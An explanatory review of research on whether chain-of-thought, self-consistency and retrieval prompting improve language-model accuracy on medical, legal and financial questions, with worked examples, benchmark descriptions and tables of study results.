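# Whether chain-of-thought, self-consistency and retrieval prompting improve language-model accuracy in specialised knowledge domains

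## What are chain-of-thought, self-consistency and retrieval prompting?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets billions of numbers called weights. People ask these models questions about medicine, law, finance and science, often ones whose answers they cannot check themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and retrieval-augmented generation are three methods meant to make the answers more accurate without changing the weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, the user asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, which is the text the model receives.

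### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), the program splits the prompt into tokens, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (typically 32,000 to 128,000), picks one, appends it to the text and starts again on the longer text. The model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so a longer answer gets more calculation. Everything the model has written, including any mistakes, becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

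Picking the most probable token each time is greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same answer on every run. The alternative is sampling, a weighted lottery in which a token with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. A setting called temperature, T, controls how even the lottery is. If the model gives token v the raw score z, its probability is

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

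If a model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the first token's probability rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

A model's parametric knowledge is the knowledge stored in its weights. A model that answers from this knowledge alone, without documents or search, is working closed-book. Experiments usually use direct answering as the baseline, where the model gives its answer without writing any reasoning. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and sometimes an instruction. A few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples before the question, and the model tends to follow their pattern.

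### One question, put four ways

Here is an invented question. A man who takes simvastatin every day for high cholesterol needs an antibiotic for a chest infection. Which of these is most likely to cause muscle damage when taken with simvastatin: (A) amoxicillin, (B) azithromycin, (C) clarithromycin or (D) doxycycline? The answer is C. Clarithromycin strongly blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin can build up in the blood until it harms muscle. Azithromycin is a tempting wrong answer because it belongs to the same family of antibiotics, the macrolides, but it hardly affects the enzyme.

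A prompt for a direct answer gives the question and the options, then ends with an unfinished sentence such as "among A through D, the answer is". The model completes the sentence with one letter, for example B. The quoted wording comes from *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), an early test of all three techniques on medical exams.

To elicit a chain of thought, the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step". The model might write that the enzyme CYP3A4 clears simvastatin, that among macrolides clarithromycin blocks this enzyme strongly and azithromycin barely does, and that clarithromycin is therefore the dangerous one. A second prompt ("Therefore, among A through D, the answer is") then extracts the letter C.

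Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced a few-shot form of chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added a short worked solution between the question and answer in each example given to the model. With eight such examples, the largest models they tried more than doubled their score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave its reasoning only after the answer, accuracy was about the same as without a chain of thought. So, at least on arithmetic, extra tokens alone do not explain the gain, and the steps have to come before the answer.

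*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples from the prompt and introduced the phrase "Let's think step by step". Adding that sentence raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, but it brought no such gain on commonsense questions. How much a chain helps depends on the kind of question. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one.

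Self-consistency starts from the same chain-of-thought prompt but samples it several times. Suppose five runs on the simvastatin question end in C, B, C, C and B. In the two stray runs the model has written that all macrolides block CYP3A4 and has settled on the wrong one. The vote returns C, three to two. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, who proposed the method, write it as

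$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for a question and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This should help because different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 and raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model had assigned to the whole chain gave 74.1%, no better than the plain count. The answers must come from a fixed set so that a program can tell when two of them agree. The method therefore works for multiple-choice letters and numbers, but not for a page of legal advice unless someone supplies a test for whether two pieces of advice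 are equivalent.

In retrieval prompting, a program searches for relevant text before the model answers. For the simvastatin question, it might find two passages in a drug reference, one stating that strong CYP3A4 blockers raise simvastatin levels and can cause muscle breakdown, and the other that clarithromycin is a strong CYP3A4 blocker and azithromycin is not. The program pastes both passages above the question, so the model only has to combine them. If the search had returned two passages on simvastatin and diet instead, they would not have helped the model answer.

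Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage and each question into a list of numbers, so that multiplying the two lists would give relevant passages a high score. A language model then wrote its answer from the question and the best-scoring passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the system reached 44.5%, against 34.5% for a much larger model that answered without retrieval. Lewis and colleagues trained the part that encodes the question together with the part that writes the answer. Most later work under the same name trains neither part and pastes the retrieved text into the prompt. Liévin and colleagues did this with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the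 words they share with the question. The language model in the 2020 system could also draw on what it had learned in training, and the system was right 11.8% of the time on questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

A model that answers B to the simvastatin question may have made one of three errors, and the letter alone doesn't show which. It may never have stored the fact that clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4. It may have stored that fact but failed to recall it. Or it may have produced every fact needed but combined them badly, for instance by reasoning from "macrolide" straight to azithromycin.

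Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it finish the sentence or answer a question placed there. To test recall, they asked plain questions without that lead-in, in two wordings and in both directions (who played first at this club, where did this band first play). A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight attempts, were correct. With reasoning switched off, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall between a quarter and a third of them. The gap is wide, though part of it comes from the definitions, since storage requires success on only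 one of two tasks and recall requires success on all four questions. Smaller models lack more of the facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor recoverable was 85% for the smallest model and 23% for the largest.

These are encyclopaedia facts about fairly prominent subjects, and Calderon and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for other material. A drug warning issued last month or a ruling from a minor court could easily be missing from any model's weights.

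Models also often combine facts badly. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes 39% of 120 mistakes by GPT-4o on hard exam questions to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. The missing-knowledge category includes both facts the model never stored and facts it failed to recall. The causes also overlap. A doctor on Liévin's team read 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote for US medical licensing questions. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 29 contained a faulty reasoning step, 25 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge and 17 contained a misreading of the question, so many had at least two faults, and fixing one would not always have corrected the answer.

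Of the three techniques, only retrieval brings in outside information, so it alone can in principle supply a fact the model never learned. It can also help when the model has learned a fact but fails to recall it, because the retrieved text puts that fact in the prompt. It does little when the model combines facts incorrectly, unless a retrieved passage states the conclusion.

Chain-of-thought prompting is meant to reduce mistakes in combining facts by letting the model make one inference at a time and write down each result. It may also help the model recall facts, because each written step becomes part of the context for predicting the next token. For example, a sentence about CYP3A4 makes the names of drugs that block CYP3A4 more likely to follow. But chain-of-thought prompting cannot supply knowledge missing from the model's weights, and a model that has not learned about a drug interaction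 can still write a fluent sentence about it.

Voting returns the answer the model gives most often, so it corrects only errors that vary from run to run. If the model slips in two runs of five, or recalls the fact in only three of five, the vote still comes out right. But if it makes the same mistake in most runs, the vote returns that mistake.

### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from a few sets of exam questions. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set compiled from medical licensing exams and mock tests. Its English part has 12,723 questions, each with four options, and many of them describe a patient. MedMCQA has about 193,000 much shorter questions from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers and normally supplies the abstract, so it tests reading more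 than memory.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from school level to professional law and medicine, with four options per question. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions have errors. MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines with up to ten options each, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to about 10%. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with one agreed answer and no options.

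Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick an answer from a list when they had failed to produce it unaided, especially when the question reversed the direction in which the source text stated the fact. A multiple-choice exam score may therefore overstate how well a model will answer a doctor's open question.

### What counts as a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same model on the same questions and changes only the technique. Many impressive-looking comparisons don't meet this standard. On MedQA, Liévin and colleagues report 46.0% for InstructGPT answering directly and 60.2% for a related model, Codex, with five worked examples, a chain of thought and a vote over 100 samples. The 14-point difference combines the effects of four changes, so readers can't tell from these figures how much the chain of thought contributed.

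Small changes in prompt wording can distort a comparison between direct and step-by-step prompting. Kojima and colleagues ran their baseline on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, using two different phrases to draw out the final answer. Direct answering scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with the other, while step-by-step prompting scored 54.8% and 52.3%. The technique therefore seems to add 42 points with the first phrase and to subtract two with the second. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) guarded against this by tailoring the answer-extraction program to each model and dataset, and by checking that the "direct" answers came early in the output. They add that a fair test would also match the amount of computation, because a chain of thought takes more computation than a single letter. The difference is larger when self-consistency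 samples forty chains.

An overall score also hides traffic in both directions. A technique repairs some answers, turning them from wrong to right, and spoils others that were right before. If a is the accuracy before, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a prompting technique corrects a quarter of its wrong answers but spoils a tenth of its right ones. The model gains 100 right answers and loses 60, so its accuracy rises by four percentage points. At the same rates, a model that already answers 900 correctly gains 25 and loses 90, so its accuracy falls by 6.5 points. In practice the rates differ between models, and when answers are sampled, simply asking again will correct a few and spoil a few. Still, the more accurate a model already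 is, the higher the correction rate must be relative to the spoiling rate. To break even, it must be 1.5 times the spoiling rate at 60% accuracy and nine times at 90%.

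## On which kinds of expert question does step-by-step prompting help?

Step-by-step prompting helps mostly on questions that need calculation or formal logic. Sprague and colleagues found this by pooling published results and then running their own tests. They call a question symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic ("What is 12 × 4?") or first-order logic. "Which antibiotic suits this patient?" isn't symbolic, because there is no agreed formal system for choosing antibiotics. Many questions fall in between. A murder mystery may rest on a logical rule (the culprit had motive, means and opportunity), but deciding whether a character had a motive takes common sense.

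The pooled results cover 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on the same model and dataset. They come from 110 papers, found by searching 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without.

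A few tasks outside those three categories also showed large gains, including a test of legal arguments in civil procedure. Sprague and colleagues respond that this test also needs substantial reasoning. That may be true, but if every gain in law is attributed to logical reasoning, no such gain could count against the rule.

Their own tests covered 20 datasets and 14 models, with these average accuracies:

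| Kind of question | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, school science) | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (law-school admission test, mysteries) | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which datasets benefited.

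All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. The strongest were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the figures are for a generation of models that developers have since replaced. The tests also can't show whether step-by-step prompting helps on very hard science questions, because every model scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA under both prompts, about what guessing would give.

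### The equals sign

The 4-point gain on knowledge questions looks like an exception, since these exams cover medicine and law as well as physics. Sprague and colleagues therefore split the MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions by whether the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

About a tenth of MMLU questions had an equals sign. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score on the whole exam by 4.2 points, and 2.4 of those points came from that tenth. This works out to a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, 44% of questions had an equals sign, and they accounted for 17.1 of the 17.7 points that GPT-4o gained. The gain was about 39 points on those questions and 1 point on the others.

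The pattern is more consistent on MMLU-Pro, where questions with an equals sign accounted for 51% to 98% of each model's gain, than on MMLU, where they accounted for 10% to 100%. The 10% figure is for Llama 2 7B, an old, small model that gained 5.4 of its 6 points on questions without an equals sign. So writing out steps may help weak models in a way that stronger models don't need.

A subject's name is a poor guide to whether its questions need calculation. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro's business questions from 44.0% to 67.8%, almost exactly the same gain as in mathematics (44.5% to 68.3%), because many business questions require calculating an amount of money. In chemistry, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 64.0%.

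The equals sign is of limited practical use for predicting whether a chain will help, because it often appears only in the chain itself, after the model has already done the reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found no feature that indicated when a chain would help on questions outside mathematics.

### Why written steps help with calculation

In an invented dosing question, a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. How many millilitres should the child get? Planning means seeing that the answer is 18 × 15 ÷ 24, and execution means working out 270 and then 11.25. A chain of thought could help with either.

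Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution on arithmetic and logic problems. The model first wrote a formal plan, either a short Python program for arithmetic or a set of logical statements for logic. It then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan. For many models and datasets, most of the gain over direct answering came from working through the steps, and little came from having a plan. The software usually did better still, and Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers".

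Their scores on a harder version of GSM8K support the same conclusion. This version replaces the numbers in the school word problems with larger ones, which makes the arithmetic harder without changing the plan. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o solved 95.8% of the original problems and 60.3% of the altered ones. Some of that drop could also be because the model had seen the original problems in training. Either way, someone who needs a drug dose or a bond price would do better to have the model write a program and a computer run it.

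A newer experiment complicates this account. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small models on 25 tasks. Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% on Qwen 2.5 7B, though some tasks got worse. They then used the direct prompt again, but altered the model's hidden state just before it began to answer. The hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. With this one change, the models reached 85% and 86% while writing a tenth as many tokens as a chain of thought.

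If a single nudge can replace most of the written steps, the steps may serve partly to put the model in the right state rather than to carry out a calculation. But Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate nudge for each question from states they had already sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows what these models could reach from a direct prompt, but its method can't replace step-by-step prompting for someone who doesn't already know the answer.

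Chemistry also shows a limit to the benefit. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model at three stages of training in chemical reasoning, using 5,000 reactions and eight attempts at each. Adding instructions to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more did not raise accuracy at any stage. The changes were at most 1.03 points, and four of the nine were reliably negative after a correction for multiple comparisons. The model already reasoned without being told to, so the experiment compared different amounts of reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning. Prompting for a chain of thought can raise accuracy on chemistry questions by more than 20 points when the model would otherwise answer at once, but it can add nothing when the model already reasons.

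### Finance

If step-by-step prompting helps mainly with symbolic questions, it should substantially improve accuracy on finance exams, which mix calculation with definitions and rules. In *FinCoT*, Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of 7 to 12 billion weights on 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. Adding a general instruction to reason step by step raised accuracy on seven of the nine. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 74.4% to 82.4%.

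With its built-in reasoning switched on, the same model scored 88.2% without the step-by-step instruction, and adding the instruction raised its score by only 0.9 points. The instruction alone therefore improved accuracy by a little over half as much as built-in reasoning did. The two models that lost accuracy with the instruction fell by 0.3 and 10.7 points. Their developers had trained both to reason about finance.

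These results fit the prediction, but they are a weak test of it. Nitarach and colleagues sorted the questions into ten topics, such as derivatives and economics, but not by whether they required arithmetic. Their baseline prompt contained only the question, so the model could still reason step by step. Google's Gemma 3 12B also gained 25 points, from 52.8% to 77.8%. A gain that large suggests that the grading program may have failed to read some of the answers to the baseline prompt.

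### Medicine

Few medical exam questions contain an equation, so the divide between questions with and without equations predicts small gains, which is what researchers have found. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,785 questions from 14 years of Iran's national medical exams and tested step-by-step prompting on four models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained about 2 points, while two small models, the medical Meditron3 and the Persian Dorna, gained almost nothing. GPT-4.1 started at 83%, and 2 points on the 5,236 test questions is about a hundred more correct answers.

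The gains were largest on clinical questions, which describe a patient or ask for a diagnosis and make up about 70% of the set. The rest cover basic science and theory. Clinical cases take several inferences, from the symptoms to a likely disease and from the disease to a treatment that this patient can tolerate, although they aren't symbolic in Sprague and colleagues' sense. Pharmacology questions often ask for a single fact, and most models scored best on them when they answered directly. So the number of inferences seems to matter within medicine even where there is nothing to calculate, but the effect is only about 2 points, compared with 20 or more in mathematics.

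A physician who read GPT-4.1's chains found that some contained faulty reasoning, missed facts, confused very similar options or applied foreign medical protocols to Iranian patients. In one question, a 13-year-old with a dog bite needs protection against tetanus. Iranian children usually get their last routine tetanus dose at six, and the Iranian protocol calls for both an antibody injection and a vaccine booster, while Western guidelines often recommend the booster alone. A model that reasons correctly from the Western rule still gets this question wrong, and a longer chain would not help.

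In *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*, Le, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested models on PubMedQA with the abstracts included in the prompt, which removed most of the need for recall. Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on the two smaller models, from 64.6% to 62.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.2% to 67.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. It raised accuracy on the two larger ones, from 76.4% to 78.4% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 65.8% to 72.8% on Qwen 2.5 14B.

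Three of the four changes are too small to trust, although the pattern looks like the same split by model size as in the Iranian exams. The PubMedQA test has 500 questions, so a 2-point change is ten questions. The 7-point gain on Qwen 2.5 14B is larger, but that model's direct score was lower than the smaller Qwen model's, which suggests the gain reflects a poor baseline more than a large benefit from reasoning. After Le and colleagues trained the models further on PubMedQA questions, each model's direct and step-by-step scores were within 1.4 points of each other.

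If only some medical questions benefit from reasoning, a model could save computation by reasoning only on those. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, tested a prompt that asks the model to decide first whether a question needs reasoning, and then either write a chain of thought or answer at once. They compared this selective method with reasoning on every question, using two small models and four medical datasets.

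Selective reasoning cut running time by 13% to 45%. Accuracy fell in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and rose in the other two. The larger rise was 5.7 points, but it came on a Spanish exam set with only 244 questions, so it amounts to 14 more correct answers. On average, accuracy fell by about half a point. In a further test on Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose as the requested chain length grew to about 200 or 300 words, and fell beyond that.

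So small models can skip the reasoning on some medical questions with little loss of accuracy, which fits the view that many of these questions mainly test recall. But Zhan and colleagues did not report scores for answering every question directly, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models chose the right questions to reason about, or whether reasoning helped at all.

Comparing scores across these papers also requires care. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0% on PubMedQA in Le and colleagues' tests and 74.8% in Zhan and colleagues' tests. That 12.8-point gap is several times larger than most of the effects either group set out to measure.

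### Law

Legal work involves applying rules, but the rules are in ordinary language, and much of the difficulty is deciding whether the facts fit the words. Legal questions could therefore behave like logic questions or like common-sense ones. The scores that Sprague and colleagues report for the US law-school admission test suggest the latter. On its logical-reasoning questions, which ask the reader to analyse short arguments, the 14 models averaged 65.9% with direct answers and 65.2% with a chain of thought. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points, but several small models lost more than that. However, the admission test requires no knowledge of law, and the civil-procedure task that showed a large gain is closer to what lawyers do.

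The most detailed legal study, *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning...* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model reasons better when an expert lays out the steps. Its dataset, MSLR, draws on 1,389 official Chinese documents on insider trading. Legal scholars worked out the chain of reasoning that such decisions follow. For each case, human annotators and a language model then recorded about 43 details along that chain, such as dates, amounts and legal grounds.

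The standard prompt in this study gave the facts of the case and asked for "a complete chain of reasoning with final conclusions". This was already a chain-of-thought prompt, and the study did not test a prompt that asked for a direct answer. A second prompt added the experts' sequence of steps: how the inside information arose, whether the person knew it, what they traded, what they gained illegally, which law applies and what the penalty should be. A third told the model to devise its own sequence and then follow it.

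Yu and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The first score is the share of the recorded details that the model's reasoning matched. The second is a grade of A, B or C for the logic of each answer, given by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its grades agreed with those of legal experts 88% of the time on a sample of 380. Neither score is the percentage of cases decided correctly, so the results can't be compared with exam accuracies.

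With the experts' steps, both scores rose for all four models specialised for law and for most of the general models. GPT-4o went from 66.1 to 71.8 on matched details and from 68.5 to 89.0 on logic. But the logic score fell for five of the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 94.8 to 62.7, and QwQ-32B from 93.7 to 59.9. Both also matched fewer of the recorded details. Legal experts who read the outputs found that the imposed steps led reasoning models to misapply legal provisions and make up parts of the analysis.

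The gains should be discounted somewhat, because the experts' sequence lists the headings under which the annotators recorded their details, so prompts that included it also indicated what the scoring would count. The losses are harder to dismiss, because the reasoning models did worse despite having the same information.

### What an expert's template adds

Nitarach and colleagues tested expert templates in finance using a simpler measure, the percentage of right answers. They gave each model the exam questions with four different prompts. The plain prompt was the question alone, and the unstructured prompt added a general instruction to reason step by step. The structured prompt had the model put its reasoning and answer in separate marked blocks. The expert prompt, called FinCoT, kept those blocks and added flowcharts, written as text, that showed how an analyst would tackle each kind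 of problem.

An AI research tool gathered the material for the flowcharts from textbooks and study guides, people with financial training checked it, and people who had passed the highest level of the CFA exam reviewed the results, so "expert-written" slightly overstates the experts' role. Each of the nine flowcharts took experts about two hours.

| Model | Plain | Unstructured | Structured | Expert flowcharts |
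|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 52.8% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
| Fin-R1 | 65.7% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 78.4% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 79.8% |
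| Fin-o1-8B | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

The expert flowcharts scored highest on three of the nine models and the general instruction on four. On average, the plain prompt scored 69.6%, the unstructured one 76.4%, the structured one 76.8% and the expert one 77.0%, so nearly all the benefit comes from getting the model to reason at all. The expert prompt's small lead depends on DianJin-R1, a model trained on financial reasoning that did badly with both general prompts. Without that model, the expert prompt averages 76.7% and the unstructured one 77.5%.

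Nitarach and colleagues also tested each flowchart alone, using it for every question whatever the topic. Qwen3-8B-Base scored between 78.9% and 80.7% over the whole exam with any single flowchart, against 80.5% with the full set, and most of the other models showed the same pattern. DianJin-R1 was again the exception, scoring at most 71.8% with a single flowchart and 79.8% with the full set. If the financial content mattered, a flowchart for derivatives should have been little use on questions about economics or company accounts. On most models, then, the flowcharts seem to have worked as a general cue to proceed in an orderly way, and their financial content added little that these scores can detect.

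The flowcharts made some answers much shorter. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged about 3,420 tokens per question with the structured prompt and about 380 with the expert prompt, and its accuracy rose by 2 points. An untuned model like this one can ramble, and a flowchart gives it a place to stop. Answers from Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on were about a tenth shorter. The flowcharts also lengthen the prompt, which offsets part of the reduction in tokens.

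The two studies agree that a template can help models with little training in how to reason, and that it tends to do nothing or do harm on models that developers have trained to reason. They differ on how much the expert's content matters, which may be because their tasks differ. A multiple-choice question in finance already specifies what to find, but an insider-trading case does not list the points that a decision must settle. The experts' sequence therefore adds information that "think step by step" cannot supply. An expert may not be necessary even for these cases, since Yu and colleagues report that models reasoned better with a sequence of their own than with the experts' one, and that the models' sequences, though varied, covered the same core legal elements.

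## Why does step-by-step prompting sometimes lower accuracy?

Several models in the comparisons above lost accuracy when they reasoned step by step, mostly by a few points on small tests. Two larger medical studies found losses that chance can't explain, one on patient records and one on exam questions. A lower score doesn't always mean worse reasoning, because a chain of thought makes the output longer and less regular, and a grading program is then more likely to misread it.

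### Reading patient records

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical tasks in nine languages. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other asked for a step-by-step analysis first. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models had a lower average score across all the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1. The other 13 models improved, ten of them by less than a point. Wu and colleagues also tried four other wordings of both prompts on four models, and the models scored 1.2 to 3.4 points lower with the step-by-step prompt every time.

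The 87 tasks come from *BRIDGE*, a benchmark by Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025). Of these, 68 use hospital records or case reports and 19 use online consultations. Some require a diagnosis or prognosis, but many require the model to extract details from a note, assign a billing code or write a summary. In extraction tasks, an item counts only if the model recovers it with all its attributes. For summaries and open questions, the score is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases the output shares with a reference text. A correct summary therefore loses points if it has "heart attack" where the reference has "myocardial infarction".

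The result therefore reflects how well models read records and report them in a required form more than how well they answer expert questions. In support of this reading, *BRIDGE* also reports that adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, with GPT-4o going from 44.2 to 52.6. The examples were chosen at random, so they probably added little medical knowledge and mostly showed what the output should look like.

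Wu and colleagues report that stronger models lose less from step-by-step prompting. They ranked the models by direct score and split them into five groups. The average loss was 5.8% of the direct score in the top group and 9.9% in the bottom one, and a straight line fits the five averages almost perfectly. But this pattern depends on expressing the loss as a percentage. The weakest models have direct scores of roughly 10 to 22, so even a small drop is a large percentage. In points, the same scores give a larger average loss in the top group (about 2.4) than in the bottom one (about 1.7).

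Step-by-step prompting also lowered accuracy more where the model wrote longer reasoning. For four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the items in each task into ten groups by length of reasoning and compared accuracy on the same items with and without step-by-step prompting. GPT-4o's loss grew from about 5% in the shortest group to about 15% in the longest. Using the same items controls for general difficulty, but some items may be especially hard to reason about, which would lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. *BRIDGE* found the opposite relation across models, as the recent large models that wrote more scored higher on English classification tasks.

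Wu and colleagues used software to identify the medical concepts in each record and in the model's reasoning. When the two shared more concepts, scores with chain-of-thought prompting were higher and fell less far below those with direct prompting. Direct-prompting scores also rose with overlap, so some high-overlap records were probably just easier.

OpenAI's o3 checked the reasoning of four models for errors on three hard tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die. It flagged invented or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of those from the other three models. Omissions were rare except in Me-LLaMA, a medical model, where o3 flagged missing facts in 88% of chains and incomplete reasoning in 97%. The "incomplete" label includes output that breaks off mid-sentence, so Me-LLaMA may have had trouble finishing its answers. A clinician who checked a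 sample agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged, but this agreement doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. The clinician also noticed chains that treated a patient's past condition as current.

### A medical model on exam questions

Multiple-choice scores don't depend on an answer's wording the way ROUGE scores do. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave 4,183 MedMCQA questions to MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google. It scored 47.6% when asked for just the letter and 41.9% when asked to think step by step first.

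Chain-of-thought prompting spoiled 750 right answers and repaired 512 wrong ones, a net loss of 238. The direct prompt had produced about 1,991 right answers and 2,192 wrong ones, so the spoiling rate was 37.7% and the repair rate 23.4%. The change in accuracy is then

$$(1-0.476)\times 0.234 \;-\; 0.476\times 0.377 \approx -0.057$$

At this starting accuracy, a technique breaks even if its repair rate is 0.91 times its spoiling rate, but here the ratio was 0.62. The paper lists 1,511 questions as right under both prompts, while the two accuracies require about 1,241. If the listed count were correct, the rates would be nearer 33% and 27%, but the net loss would still be 238 correct answers.

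Other changes to the prompt moved the score about as much as the chain of thought did:

| How MedGemma 4B answered | Accuracy | Share of answers that were "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | 51.8% | – |
| Direct | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options only, no instruction | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Chain of thought | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three examples, chain of thought | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three examples, direct | 35.7% | 76.0% |

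Removing the instruction from the direct prompt lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly as much as adding a chain of thought did. When the prompt contained three examples, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 5.1 points. Whether a chain of thought lowers MedGemma's accuracy therefore depends on which prompts are compared. The examples seem to have pushed the model strongly towards answering A, which was correct on only 32.2% of the questions.

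The method in the top row generates no text. A program picks whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as the next token. This scored 4.2 points higher than direct answering with the same model and questions, so some of the model's errors came from how it put its answer into text or how a program read that text. The larger MedGemma 27B scored 64.5% this way on 1,000 questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast that with its 38.2% when generating text, but the lower figure is from a different test, PubMedQA.

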